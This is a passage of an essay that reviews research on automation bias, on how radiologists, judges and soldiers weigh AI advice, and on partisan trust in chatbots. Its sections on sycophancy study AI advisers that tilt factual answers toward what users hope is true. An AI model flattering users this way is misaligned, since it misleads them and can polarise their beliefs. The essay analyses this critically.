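Unlike the retired teacher, radiologists, judges and soldiers have years of training, make the same kind of decision repeatedly, and may have to answer for their mistakes. Many researchers still worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. But in one of the largest experiments on doctors, participants gave too little weight to an accurate AI.

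### Radiologists and an accurate AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each image, they estimated the probability of various conditions and recommended whether to follow them up. Sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

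The AI dated from 2019, yet its assessments agreed with the specialists' more closely than those of 78 percent of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced their errors by 4 percent. Only 16 percent of the radiologists said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust can't explain much of why its predictions failed to improve their accuracy.

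The researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave their own view and the AI's evidence when combining the two. Both weights, which apply to the logarithm of the odds, should have been 1. The radiologists gave their own view a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50 percent chance of having pneumonia, and the AI's evidence should raise that to 94 percent. At a weight of 0.26, she raises it only to 67 percent.

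Giving the AI too little weight wouldn't have done any harm by itself, because adjusting partway in the right direction still brings a radiologist closer to the truth. But the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 10 percent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an image and puts the probability at 40 percent, while the AI puts it at 30 percent. She should probably lower her estimate, since the AI is more accurate and reached a lower figure from the same image. But 30 percent is well above the usual 10, so it looks like further evidence of disease. With the estimated weights, she would raise her estimate to about 50 percent. This fits the experiment, where the AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a condition was absent and misled them when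 it was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, also argued for separate roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol. In a Radiological Society of North America press release (RSNA, 2025), Rajpurkar describes his field as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

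A hospital using a better AI today might get different results, but the underweighting is not limited to one old model or to numerical predictions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same neglect in an experiment where the AI gave qualitative recommendations. A bigger limitation is that the stakes were low, because the radiologists knew they were reading old cases and that no patient would suffer from a mistake. Some of them could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference, but a bonus is a much weaker incentive than the risk of harming a patient or being sued.

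### AI in a working hospital

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied radiologists who used AI on real patients to look for pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs. Disagreement between the radiologists and the AI fell sharply soon after the system was introduced, then levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists may have learned when the AI was right or may have stopped checking it.

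In some of the remaining disagreements, radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't found. In 54 percent of follow-up scans of these patients within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot. If those patients never had one, more than half of these overrides were false alarms. But some clots may have dissolved with treatment before the second scan, and doctors don't rescan everyone.

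The radiologists also differed greatly: some rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar spread in the benefits, with 48 percent of their radiologists doing better with AI and the rest doing no better or worse. An average for the whole profession can therefore hide both kinds of mistake, because different people make them.

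The results in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) give little sign that wrong AI predictions misled physicians as a group. Physicians using AI were much less accurate on cases it got wrong, and the paper suggests at one point that they trusted it too much. But physicians without AI did about as badly on the same cases, which were probably just harder, so the low accuracy alone doesn't show that physicians followed the AI. Doctors who were not radiologists depended on the AI more and were more vulnerable to its mistakes, so expertise may give some protection.

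### Judges and risk scores

Some evidence comes from courts, where many American judges receive a score estimating how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. The formulas behind these scores are usually far simpler than modern AI, and judges are generally free to decide differently from what the score suggests.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high risk scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

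Many of the departures concerned young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises a defendant's score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a light sentence despite a high score may believe the prediction and still think a teenager deserves less punishment. If we counted every such sentence as a failure to heed good advice, we would be assuming that preventing crime is the only purpose of sentencing.

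Bail decisions are a cleaner test because their main purpose is to predict what a defendant will do before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it didn't have and reacted less to dramatic events.

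These figures are estimates because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If they are roughly right, a ban on overrides would improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' worse. A court could instead track each judge's overrides and show judges the results. This kind of feedback helped people in Jones and colleagues' experiments recognise a bad adviser.

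### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested reliance on AI in a military task with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Most then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

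After receiving advice, people changed their first answer 23 percent of the time. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong, so it should have contradicted their first answer in about half the rounds, which means people gave way in up to 46 percent of disagreements. They switched most often for a human adviser who had undergone "extensive testing and training", but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for an AI than for a human.

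Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits. After adjusting for other differences between people, they estimated that those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after its advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most.

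This is weaker evidence about automation bias than the title suggests. The experiment counted a switch the same way whether the AI was right or wrong, so the people who switched least may have rejected good advice as well as bad. It also included few real experts, as only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The participants were members of the public, whereas soldiers train for the task and know that a mistake could kill their own side. Horowitz and Kahn argue that soldiers would still behave similarly in such a simple task.

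In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to decide whether to fire a simulated missile, and tried to make the decision feel more serious by reminding them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random before they chose whether to fire.

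In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their judgment in 58 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72 percent initially to 54 percent after the robot disagreed. People who changed their judgment had been less confident initially, and they were no more confident afterwards. In a second experiment, with virtual robots, participants also reversed their judgment in most cases of disagreement.

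Deferring to the robot would have been sensible if it had been more accurate than the participants. They could not tell, because they never learned which answers were right. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would have disagreed with them in about four of the 12 rounds, and the random robot disagreed in six, a difference few people would notice. Participants assumed the robot was competent without any evidence. In military use, commanders could prevent this mistake by testing the system and telling its operators how often it was wrong.

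The closest study to a replication with military personnel involved a moral choice instead of a factual one. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then considered an imaginary war in which saving all the civilians would result in 6 million total deaths and saving all the soldiers would result in 4 million. They could also choose one of three compromises. The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

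About half of the cadets changed their choice after this advice, 49 percent when the robot gave it and 48 percent when the human did. The cadets then received the opposite advice, to protect civilians. Of the 30 who had changed their choice the first time, 28 changed it again, and 16 ended up with their original choice.

The robot therefore had no obvious special authority, although a study this small could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Every cadet received advice, so we also can't tell how many would have changed their minds just from being asked again. But the results suggest that a commander who hears only one recommendation may decide differently from one who hears both sides, whether the adviser is a machine or a person.

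Neither experiment put anyone in danger. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automatic identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. An operator in that position may follow the system without especially trusting it, because the organisation has already decided how much checking will happen.

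Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias could decline as people learn more about AI systems, which may make such accidents rarer. The curve from the nine-country experiment gives this some support, but it compares different people at one time, so it can't show how the same officer would change over ten years. The officer might learn the system's weaknesses or, if it hardly ever failed, get out of the habit of checking it.

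### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials might also follow machine advice only when it fits what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. A set of Dutch experiments tested for this and for automation bias. Participants received a prediction of how well teachers would perform, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. The researchers expected participants to stick to the algorithm's prediction more than to the expert's, but participants did not.

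The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped minority. The effect was about the same size whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert, so the prejudice affected how participants used advice from both.

In the third experiment, the researchers gave a similar task to 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence. The Netherlands had just been through a scandal in which the tax authority, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families, many from ethnic minorities, of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The result might also reflect officials' training or a wish to look fair in a survey.

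Selective adherence to a fair algorithm can produce unfair decisions. Suppose an algorithm wrongly recommends dismissing 10 percent of the good teachers in both the majority and the minority group. A head teacher overrules 60 percent of the mistakes about majority teachers but only 20 percent of those about minority teachers. The head then dismisses 4 percent of the good majority teachers and 8 percent of the good minority teachers. Human review saves jobs in both groups but introduces a bias that the algorithm didn't have. An auditor who checked only the algorithm, or only the total number of overrides, would miss this bias.

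### Who gets the blame

Professionals also have to consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. Suppose an official and a machine disagree, and the machine is right with probability t. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the official should follow the machine whenever t is above 50 percent. Let P be the punishment for overriding a machine that was right, and Q the punishment for obeying one that was wrong. An official who wants to avoid punishment will follow the machine when t × P is greater than (1 − t) × Q, which is the same as t being greater than Q ÷ (P + Q).

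If overriding correct advice is punished four times as heavily as following wrong advice, an official trying to minimize expected punishment will follow the machine whenever it has more than a 20 percent chance of being right. If the penalties are reversed, the machine needs more than an 80 percent chance. The same cautious official could therefore look credulous in one workplace and stubborn in another.

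In medicine, a doctor's risk of being sued over a mistake probably depends on what the AI recommended. If a radiologist dismisses a tumour that the AI flagged, the patient's lawyer can show the flag to a jury. Accepting a false flag usually leads only to another scan. Radiologists who feared lawsuits might therefore raise their estimates of the chance of disease when the AI's estimate was higher, but not lower them when it was lower. Agarwal and colleagues tested this pattern and rejected it, because their radiologists also lowered their estimates when the AI rated disease very unlikely. But the study used old X-rays, over which nobody could sue the radiologists, so fear of lawsuits might still matter in a working hospital.

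A judge's mistake will probably make the newspapers if someone the judge released commits a murder, but will hardly ever be discovered if the judge jails someone harmless. An algorithm's score that recommends release gives the judge some protection from blame, but only if the public accepts it as an excuse. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, review research suggesting that the public may be reluctant to do so, because people excuse human mistakes more readily than a machine's. They also report that resistance to algorithms is often stronger among experts and in medicine, criminal justice and the military.

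Shulman's hope that fear of blame would make officials follow good AI advice depends on P being larger than Q. An institution could arrange this by protecting anyone who follows an approved system. But this would also protect people who obey the system when they have good reason to think it is wrong, as the official with the 20 percent threshold does.

One alternative is to judge officials on how they reached a decision. A hospital could require radiologists to record their own reading before they see the AI's, and to give a reason whenever they dismiss a flag or change their mind. It would discipline those who skipped these steps, whether or not the patient was harmed. A radiologist with three minutes per patient may have time for this, but an air-defence crew with seven seconds to decide does not.

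## Does political loyalty decide which AI people believe?

The Dutch civil servants did not let a stereotype decide which advice they accepted, but party loyalty may be harder to set aside. Believing the wrong AI about a tax plan does a voter almost no harm, because a single vote rarely matters, and it may keep the approval of friends. If people choose which AI to believe based on party loyalty, two political camps could hear the same correct advice and only one would follow it.

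### Trust and the party in power

In 2024 about 60 percent of both Republicans and Democrats in the United States had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. By February 2026 the figure had fallen to 53 percent among Republicans and risen to 65 percent among Democrats, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues report in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Over the same period, the share who doubted the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats, making Democrats the more doubtful party.

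Donald Trump had returned to the White House in between. Members of both parties were using the same AI systems, so the large improvements in AI over those two years are unlikely on their own to explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. Many respondents were probably judging who was in charge of AI as much as AI itself.

Individual companies show a similar pattern, with one exception. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap for Anthropic was only 1 point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

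These gaps are smaller than the doubts the parties share. Only 35 percent of Americans trust AI at least a fair amount, according to YouGov (2026), though Republicans trust it more than others do. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 59 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of Democrats were uncomfortable with letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate. With 1,000 respondents, that difference could easily be due to chance. Independents were the most reluctant, at 67 percent. Only 8 percent of American adults were using chatbots for information about the midterms in October 2026, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026).

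In a 2021 IE University survey described in Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician*, 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75 percent of Chinese respondents, 40 percent of Americans and 31 percent of Britons. The survey predates ChatGPT, and some respondents may have supported the idea mainly because they had a low opinion of politicians. Lechterman also discusses the objection that, even if AI governed better than people do, citizens might feel alienated from laws they had no part in making. Someone who holds this view would object to rule by either party's AI.

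### The name on the answer

People could reject an AI's conclusion because of who made the AI or because of the conclusion itself. Researchers have to vary one and hold the other fixed to separate these reasons.

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. To test content alone, they removed the names and asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers in pairs. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans judged nearly all the models to be biased towards Democratic views. According to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), Republicans saw a left-leaning slant at all eight companies and Democrats at seven. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, followed by those of Elon Musk's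 xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers.

When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted and trusted them more. Nobody saw a brand name, so the content must have caused the change. But content can't explain why Republicans became the more trusting party. They had rated the answers as leaning towards Democrats, yet a year later they had more confidence than Democrats in the companies that produced them. However, the surveys measured only confidence that the companies act responsibly, not whether people believe the chatbots' answers.

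In the economics experiment, a warning about ChatGPT's political bias made it less persuasive even though its task stayed the same, which comes closer to testing the effect of the source alone. So both source and content matter, but these experiments can't show which matters more.

A single experiment could compare the effect of an AI's name with the effect of its conclusion. Researchers would show Republicans and Democrats the same answer, labeled as ChatGPT's for some in each party and as Grok's for the rest, then repeat this with an answer that reached the opposite conclusion. If Republicans accepted a correct answer 60 percent of the time from Grok and 40 percent from ChatGPT, the name would account for 20 percentage points. The questions would need known answers. Many that Westwood and colleagues used, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, depend on values, and a person who rejects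 an AI's view on these has not made a mistake.

Even on questions with known answers, it is sensible to trust a slanted source less if the slant is real, but the size of the slant depends on the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models with Swiss parties. Most models were closest to the left on a voting-advice questionnaire, but closest to the centre on 48 real referendums. Grok voted yes in only three of the 48.

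### An adviser that wants to please

In the cases discussed so far, the slant was the same for every user. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, study an AI that slants its advice differently for each person. In their mathematical model, the AI knows more than the user about some fact that matters to the user, and it wants both to be accurate and to have the user feel well off. People feel better when they believe what they would like to be true, so the AI has a reason to tilt its advice toward what each user would like to believe.

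Sophisticated users expect the tilt and correct for it, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser, because the AI's answers depend less on the facts. Naive users underestimate the tilt and mistake answers that accommodate their political wishes for information. Those wishes then change their factual beliefs, which can drive the two camps apart.

An invented example, much simpler than Egorov and Sonin's model, shows both effects. A party promises that its tax cut will pay for itself. One voter supports the party and hopes the promise is true, another opposes it and hopes the promise is false, and both initially think there is a 50 percent chance that it is true. The AI knows the answer and always tells the truth when it is what the user hopes to hear. When it isn't, the AI tells the truth half the time and otherwise gives the answer the user wants.

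The supporter will hear good news 75 percent of the time, and it will be true in two-thirds of those cases. If she knows about the tilt, good news should therefore raise her belief only to 67 percent. If she is naive, it will raise her belief to 100 percent. Averaged over the answers the AI might give, the voters' belief that the cut will pay for itself ends up as follows:

| Voter | If the cut will pay for itself | If it won't |
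|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an honest AI | 100% | 0% |
| Sophisticated supporter | 67% | 33% |
| Sophisticated opponent | 67% | 33% |
| Naive supporter | 100% | 50% |
| Naive opponent | 50% | 0% |

The naive voters start with the same belief and ask the same AI, but they end up 50 points apart whatever the truth is. The sophisticated voters' beliefs don't diverge on average, but both voters learn less than they would have from an honest AI.

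Egorov and Sonin also find that the distortion matters most when people's wishes and beliefs differ. Suppose two naive supporters both want the cut to pay for itself, but one thinks the chance is 90 percent and the other only 10 percent. If the AI hides bad news half the time, it raises the first voter's belief by an average of 5 points, to 95 percent, and the second's by 45 points, to 55 percent. The average increase is (1 − p) × q, where p is the voter's initial belief and q is how often the AI hides bad news. It is larger for people who hope for something they think unlikely because an honest adviser would usually give them bad news, so a flattering one has more to hide.

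This runs against the usual worry about echo chambers, which is about people hearing what they already believe. Knowing that the AI is tilted doesn't fully protect the doubtful supporter either. If the cut really will pay for itself, an honest AI would raise her belief that it will from 10 percent to 100. The tilted AI gives her the same true answer but raises her belief only to 18 percent, because she knows it often gives that answer to please.

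The example fixes the amount of tilt, but in Egorov and Sonin's model the AI chooses it. Better-informed people in their model get less tilted and more informative advice, but greater sophistication can make the AI's communication worse even as it helps people interpret it. They also propose a way to detect the tilt when nobody knows the true answer. An auditor could tell a chatbot that a user hopes the tax cut will work or hopes it will fail, and separately vary whether the user expects it to work or fail. By comparing the answers across these combinations, the auditor could tell how closely they follow the facts.

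### Do chatbots drive people apart?

Real chatbots adapt to their users' politics. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026) describes a study in which all 21 models tested changed their language to match the user's political side. But the best experiment on whether this pushes users further apart found the opposite.

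Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make several decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or whether to support a policy. People first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without AI, after talking to an ordinary AI, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary AI made 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without AI. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82 percent expected people to move apart.

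The more sycophantic AI brought people's views together less, but it didn't push them significantly further apart than having no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn from the facts and counterarguments that remain, much like the sophisticated voters in Egorov and Sonin's model. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, perhaps because they had learned how much to discount the flattery.

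That skill may be hard to teach. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) cites research in which telling users that a system was sycophantic changed their opinion of it but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. A person who knows that an adviser flatters also has to know how much it flatters in order to correct for it.

Most of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study had little to do with party loyalty. They cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on attitudes towards four highly polarised issues, so the convergence may not extend to such issues. In the election experiments, however, chatbots increased support for a candidate even among people who had opposed that candidate. Those chatbots were instructed to argue for one side, and participants could not switch to a chatbot they liked better.

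### The Communist Party's open website

An AI can also mislead partisans without flattering them. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested AI voting advice in the week before Japan's general election of 8 February 2026. They created 36,300 imaginary voters who differed in sex, region and whether they lived in a city. Most also stated a left- or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues. Five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI searched the web and recommended one of 11 parties to each voter.

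The voter's stated opinion mattered far more than anything else. When a voter opposed changing the constitution, the chance that a model would recommend the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Other left-wing parties held much the same positions, and the Communists have only about 0.9 percent of the seats in the lower house, as Hall notes in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026). Four newer models, including one from Anthropic, showed the same pattern in March. Four of the five earlier models rarely recommended the Communists to voters who gave no opinion, so those models did not favor the party in general.

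Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which websites the models could access. The Communist Party runs a free website with its own daily newspaper, while major Japanese news organisations try to block AI companies' software from their sites. The party's website was among the most-cited sources, and models often classified its newspaper as independent journalism.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The two versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet they produced the largest shifts towards the Communists. Each imaginary voter gave only one opinion, and a model may associate that opinion with the Communists more than with their smaller rivals. Researchers could test the explanation by giving a model the same pages with and without the party's website.

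The result doesn't seem to be a general pull to the far left. In Germany, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found that an AI usually put voters in the correct ideological bloc but recommended the far-left party Die Linke to under 2 percent of them, far fewer than an expert-based method did. In both countries, an AI could recommend the wrong party on a voter's own side. A voter on guard against the other side's propaganda might not notice, because the advice would fit her general views. Discounting flattery wouldn't help either, because the error comes from the AI's sources.

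Refusals can also favour one side. GPT-5 Mini declined to recommend a party in 20 percent of all cases, but in 38 percent of cases where the voter took the right-leaning position on foreign workers. These voters could reasonably conclude that the AI was less useful to people like them and look for a different one.

### An AI for each camp

People may come to trust different AIs just by noticing which one agrees with them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 result that people who check sources against their own thinking end up trusting like-minded sources too much if that thinking is even slightly biased. Imagine a man who gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions about politics right, and two AIs that each get 80 right. The first AI makes 20 of the same mistakes as he does and no others, so it agrees with him 90 times. The second corrects all 30 of his mistakes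 but is wrong on 20 questions he got right, so it agrees with him 50 times. He will probably trust the first more, although the two are equally accurate and the second could correct three times as many of his mistakes.

At present, a Republican who chose a conservative AI brand would not get a conservative adviser. The Decoder describes a Washington Post test in which even Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing network Gab, leaned left more often than not. On the Swiss questionnaire, the leading models agreed with one another 92 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for politicians in the same party. A Republican who believed only Grok might therefore get much the same answers as a Democrat who believed only ChatGPT, and accept them more readily because they came from Grok.

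Companies could change this by making their models more partisan. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall considers whether that would bring healthy competition between informed views or media controlled by billionaires. Governments can also influence the answers. Waight and Yang (2026) found that state-coordinated media affect what models write. Demand for flattery seems limited. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic AI less useful and enjoyable, and 102 models on the market showed no trend towards greater sycophancy. But people who dislike crude flattery might still want an AI that takes their side.

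If the camps did separate, the tax-cut example suggests that naive voters would grow further apart in their beliefs, while careful ones could still learn a good deal. The supporter's AI never invents bad news, so when it tells her the cut won't pay for itself, which happens a quarter of the time, she can be certain that it won't. If she also asks an AI that flatters opponents, the two will agree half the time, and whenever they agree she can be certain of the answer. When they disagree, her estimate returns to 50 percent. This works only if she consults an AI she thinks of as the other side's and keeps her own after it gives her bad news, since bad news is the only answer from it that she can fully rely on.

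## What politicians gain or lose by accepting an AI's conclusions

A leader who completely trusts an AI, whichever party it seems to favour, can still lose votes by following its advice. The ministers who left the airports open may have believed the warning, but voters would have noticed a closure at once and might never have learned what it prevented.

### Pandering

Pandering means choosing the policy that voters favour despite having better information that it is wrong. Snyder (2011) gives the example of Earl Warren, the governor of California and later Chief Justice of the United States. Warren denounced a plan to make University of California staff sign loyalty oaths. Seven months later, facing a hard re-election fight in 1950, he proposed a law that made all state employees swear they were not Communists. His later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First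 Amendment and would probably not work, so a better adviser could not have helped him.

Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a theory of pandering in 2001, and Shotts later developed it with Scott Ashworth. In the later model, voters re-elect a leader whose decision is proved right and remove one whose decision is proved wrong, but if neither is proved, they re-elect the leader only if the decision was popular.

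A simplified calculation shows how a leader who wants to win an election can have reason to reject good advice. Let r be the probability that the unpopular policy is right, and q the chance that voters find out before the election. A leader who chooses the unpopular policy wins with probability q × r, and one who chooses the popular policy wins with probability 1 − q × r. The unpopular policy therefore gives the leader a better chance only if q × r is above one half. Suppose q is 40 percent and an AI raises the leader's estimate of r from 60 to 95 percent. The leader's chance of winning with the unpopular policy rises from 24 to 38 percent, but the chance with the popular policy is still 62 percent. Even if the leader were certain that the unpopular policy was right, choosing it would give only a 40 percent chance of winning.

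Informing the voters would do more. If q rose to 80 percent, the leader who followed the AI's advice would win 76 percent of the time. An AI that millions of people consult might achieve this, if party loyalty didn't stop them from believing it.

In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole study officials who want to stay in office and to leave a legacy. Elected officials always pander if their wish for office is strong and voters learn nothing before the next election, but they choose the best policy if voters are likely enough to learn the truth. Judges, the paper's term for officials who never face re-election, have no reason to pander, but the public can't remove a judge whose aims differ from its own.

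Maskin and Tirole also argue that politicians are less likely than judges to make the effort to find out which policy is best. With an AI, finding out could take almost no effort, but a politician who intended to do the popular thing anyway would have little use for the answer.

### A flood with a 2 percent chance

Suppose a $10 million barrier would prevent a flood that has a 2 percent chance of happening this term and would do $1 billion of damage. On average, the barrier would save $20 million in this term alone, twice its cost. But the governor would lose 3 points of support by raising taxes to pay for it. Without the barrier, she would lose 40 points if the flood came, but at a 2 percent chance that averages only 0.8 points, so she declines to build it.

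An AI could correct her estimate of the risk, with these results:

| Chance of a flood this term | Value of the barrier | Expected loss of support if she doesn't build | Does she build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | 0.4 points | No |
| 2% | $20 million | 0.8 points | No |
| 5% | $50 million | 2 points | No |
| 10% | $100 million | 4 points | Yes |

The barrier is worth its cost whenever the chance of a flood is above 1 percent, but building it helps the governor only when the chance is above 7.5 percent (3 ÷ 40). Between those figures, she would reject good advice however well she understood it. At 2 percent, even more blame after a flood wouldn't change her mind, because she would have to lose more than 150 points of support, and the most anyone can lose is 100.

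The electoral case for building would be stronger over a longer period. If the barrier lasted five terms, the chance of at least one flood in that time would be about 10 percent, and her party could expect to lose about 4 points by not building. But a governor who expects to leave after one term has little electoral reason to consider the other four terms.

### Do voters care about prevention?

American presidents seem to have faced a similar choice. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending in US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes from spending on disaster relief but, on average, gained none from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of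 it within a single election cycle. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about 16 times as much on relief (an average of $3.05 billion a year) as on preparedness ($195 million).

They suggest several possible reasons. Relief mostly reaches people as direct payments, soon after a disaster that was in the news. Preparedness spending mostly goes to things everyone shares, and the benefits may come years after the president has left office. Voters also can't see how much damage there would have been without it. An AI might estimate that damage well, but voters would have to trust its estimate.

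In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters do care about prevention. In two large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less money for relief. They also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. People may not vote the way they answer surveys, but ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other ballot measures.

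Both results could be right if voters value prevention but seldom hear who paid for it. In a study described in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino also attribute opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information. Politicians may be misinformed too. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about disaster relief than about preparedness.

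In that case the governor may be wrong about the 3 points. If building the barrier would lose her only half a point, an AI that measured public opinion accurately could persuade her to build it without appealing to her conscience. But if voters never hear about the barrier, she gets no credit for it, and the tax rise may be the only part they notice.

### What officials do with evidence from people

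How politicians respond to research by humans gives some idea of how they would respond to advice from an AI. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. In a separate experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they did.

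These mayors had an easy choice, since a reminder letter is cheap, brings in money and offends few people. The study shows that ignorance is an obstacle, but not that a mayor would accept evidence for closing a popular hospital.

Governments often fail to adopt even cheap improvements. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials of changes to their communications with residents. The cities adopted the tested changes in only 27 percent of cases, and the strength of the evidence barely predicted which ones. The best predictor was whether the city had been sending the letter or message before the trial. Cities adopted 67 percent of changes to existing communications but only 12 percent of new communications, probably because someone was already in charge of sending the existing ones.

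Ideology also affects how politicians read evidence. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians figures on the performance of public services. Politicians were more likely to misread figures that conflicted with their views, for example on whether private providers do better than public ones. The researchers expected more evidence to reduce this bias, but the bias increased.

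An AI adviser would remove the obstacle the Brazilian mayors faced, because any official can now get a summary of the evidence on tax collection within a minute. It could also do some of the work the American cities neglected, such as drafting a letter and scheduling the mailing, though someone would still have to approve the cost. It might not reduce the influence of ideology, and if the Danish result applies to chatbots, their long, detailed answers could increase it. It would barely change the governor's electoral incentives.

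### Chatbots in government offices

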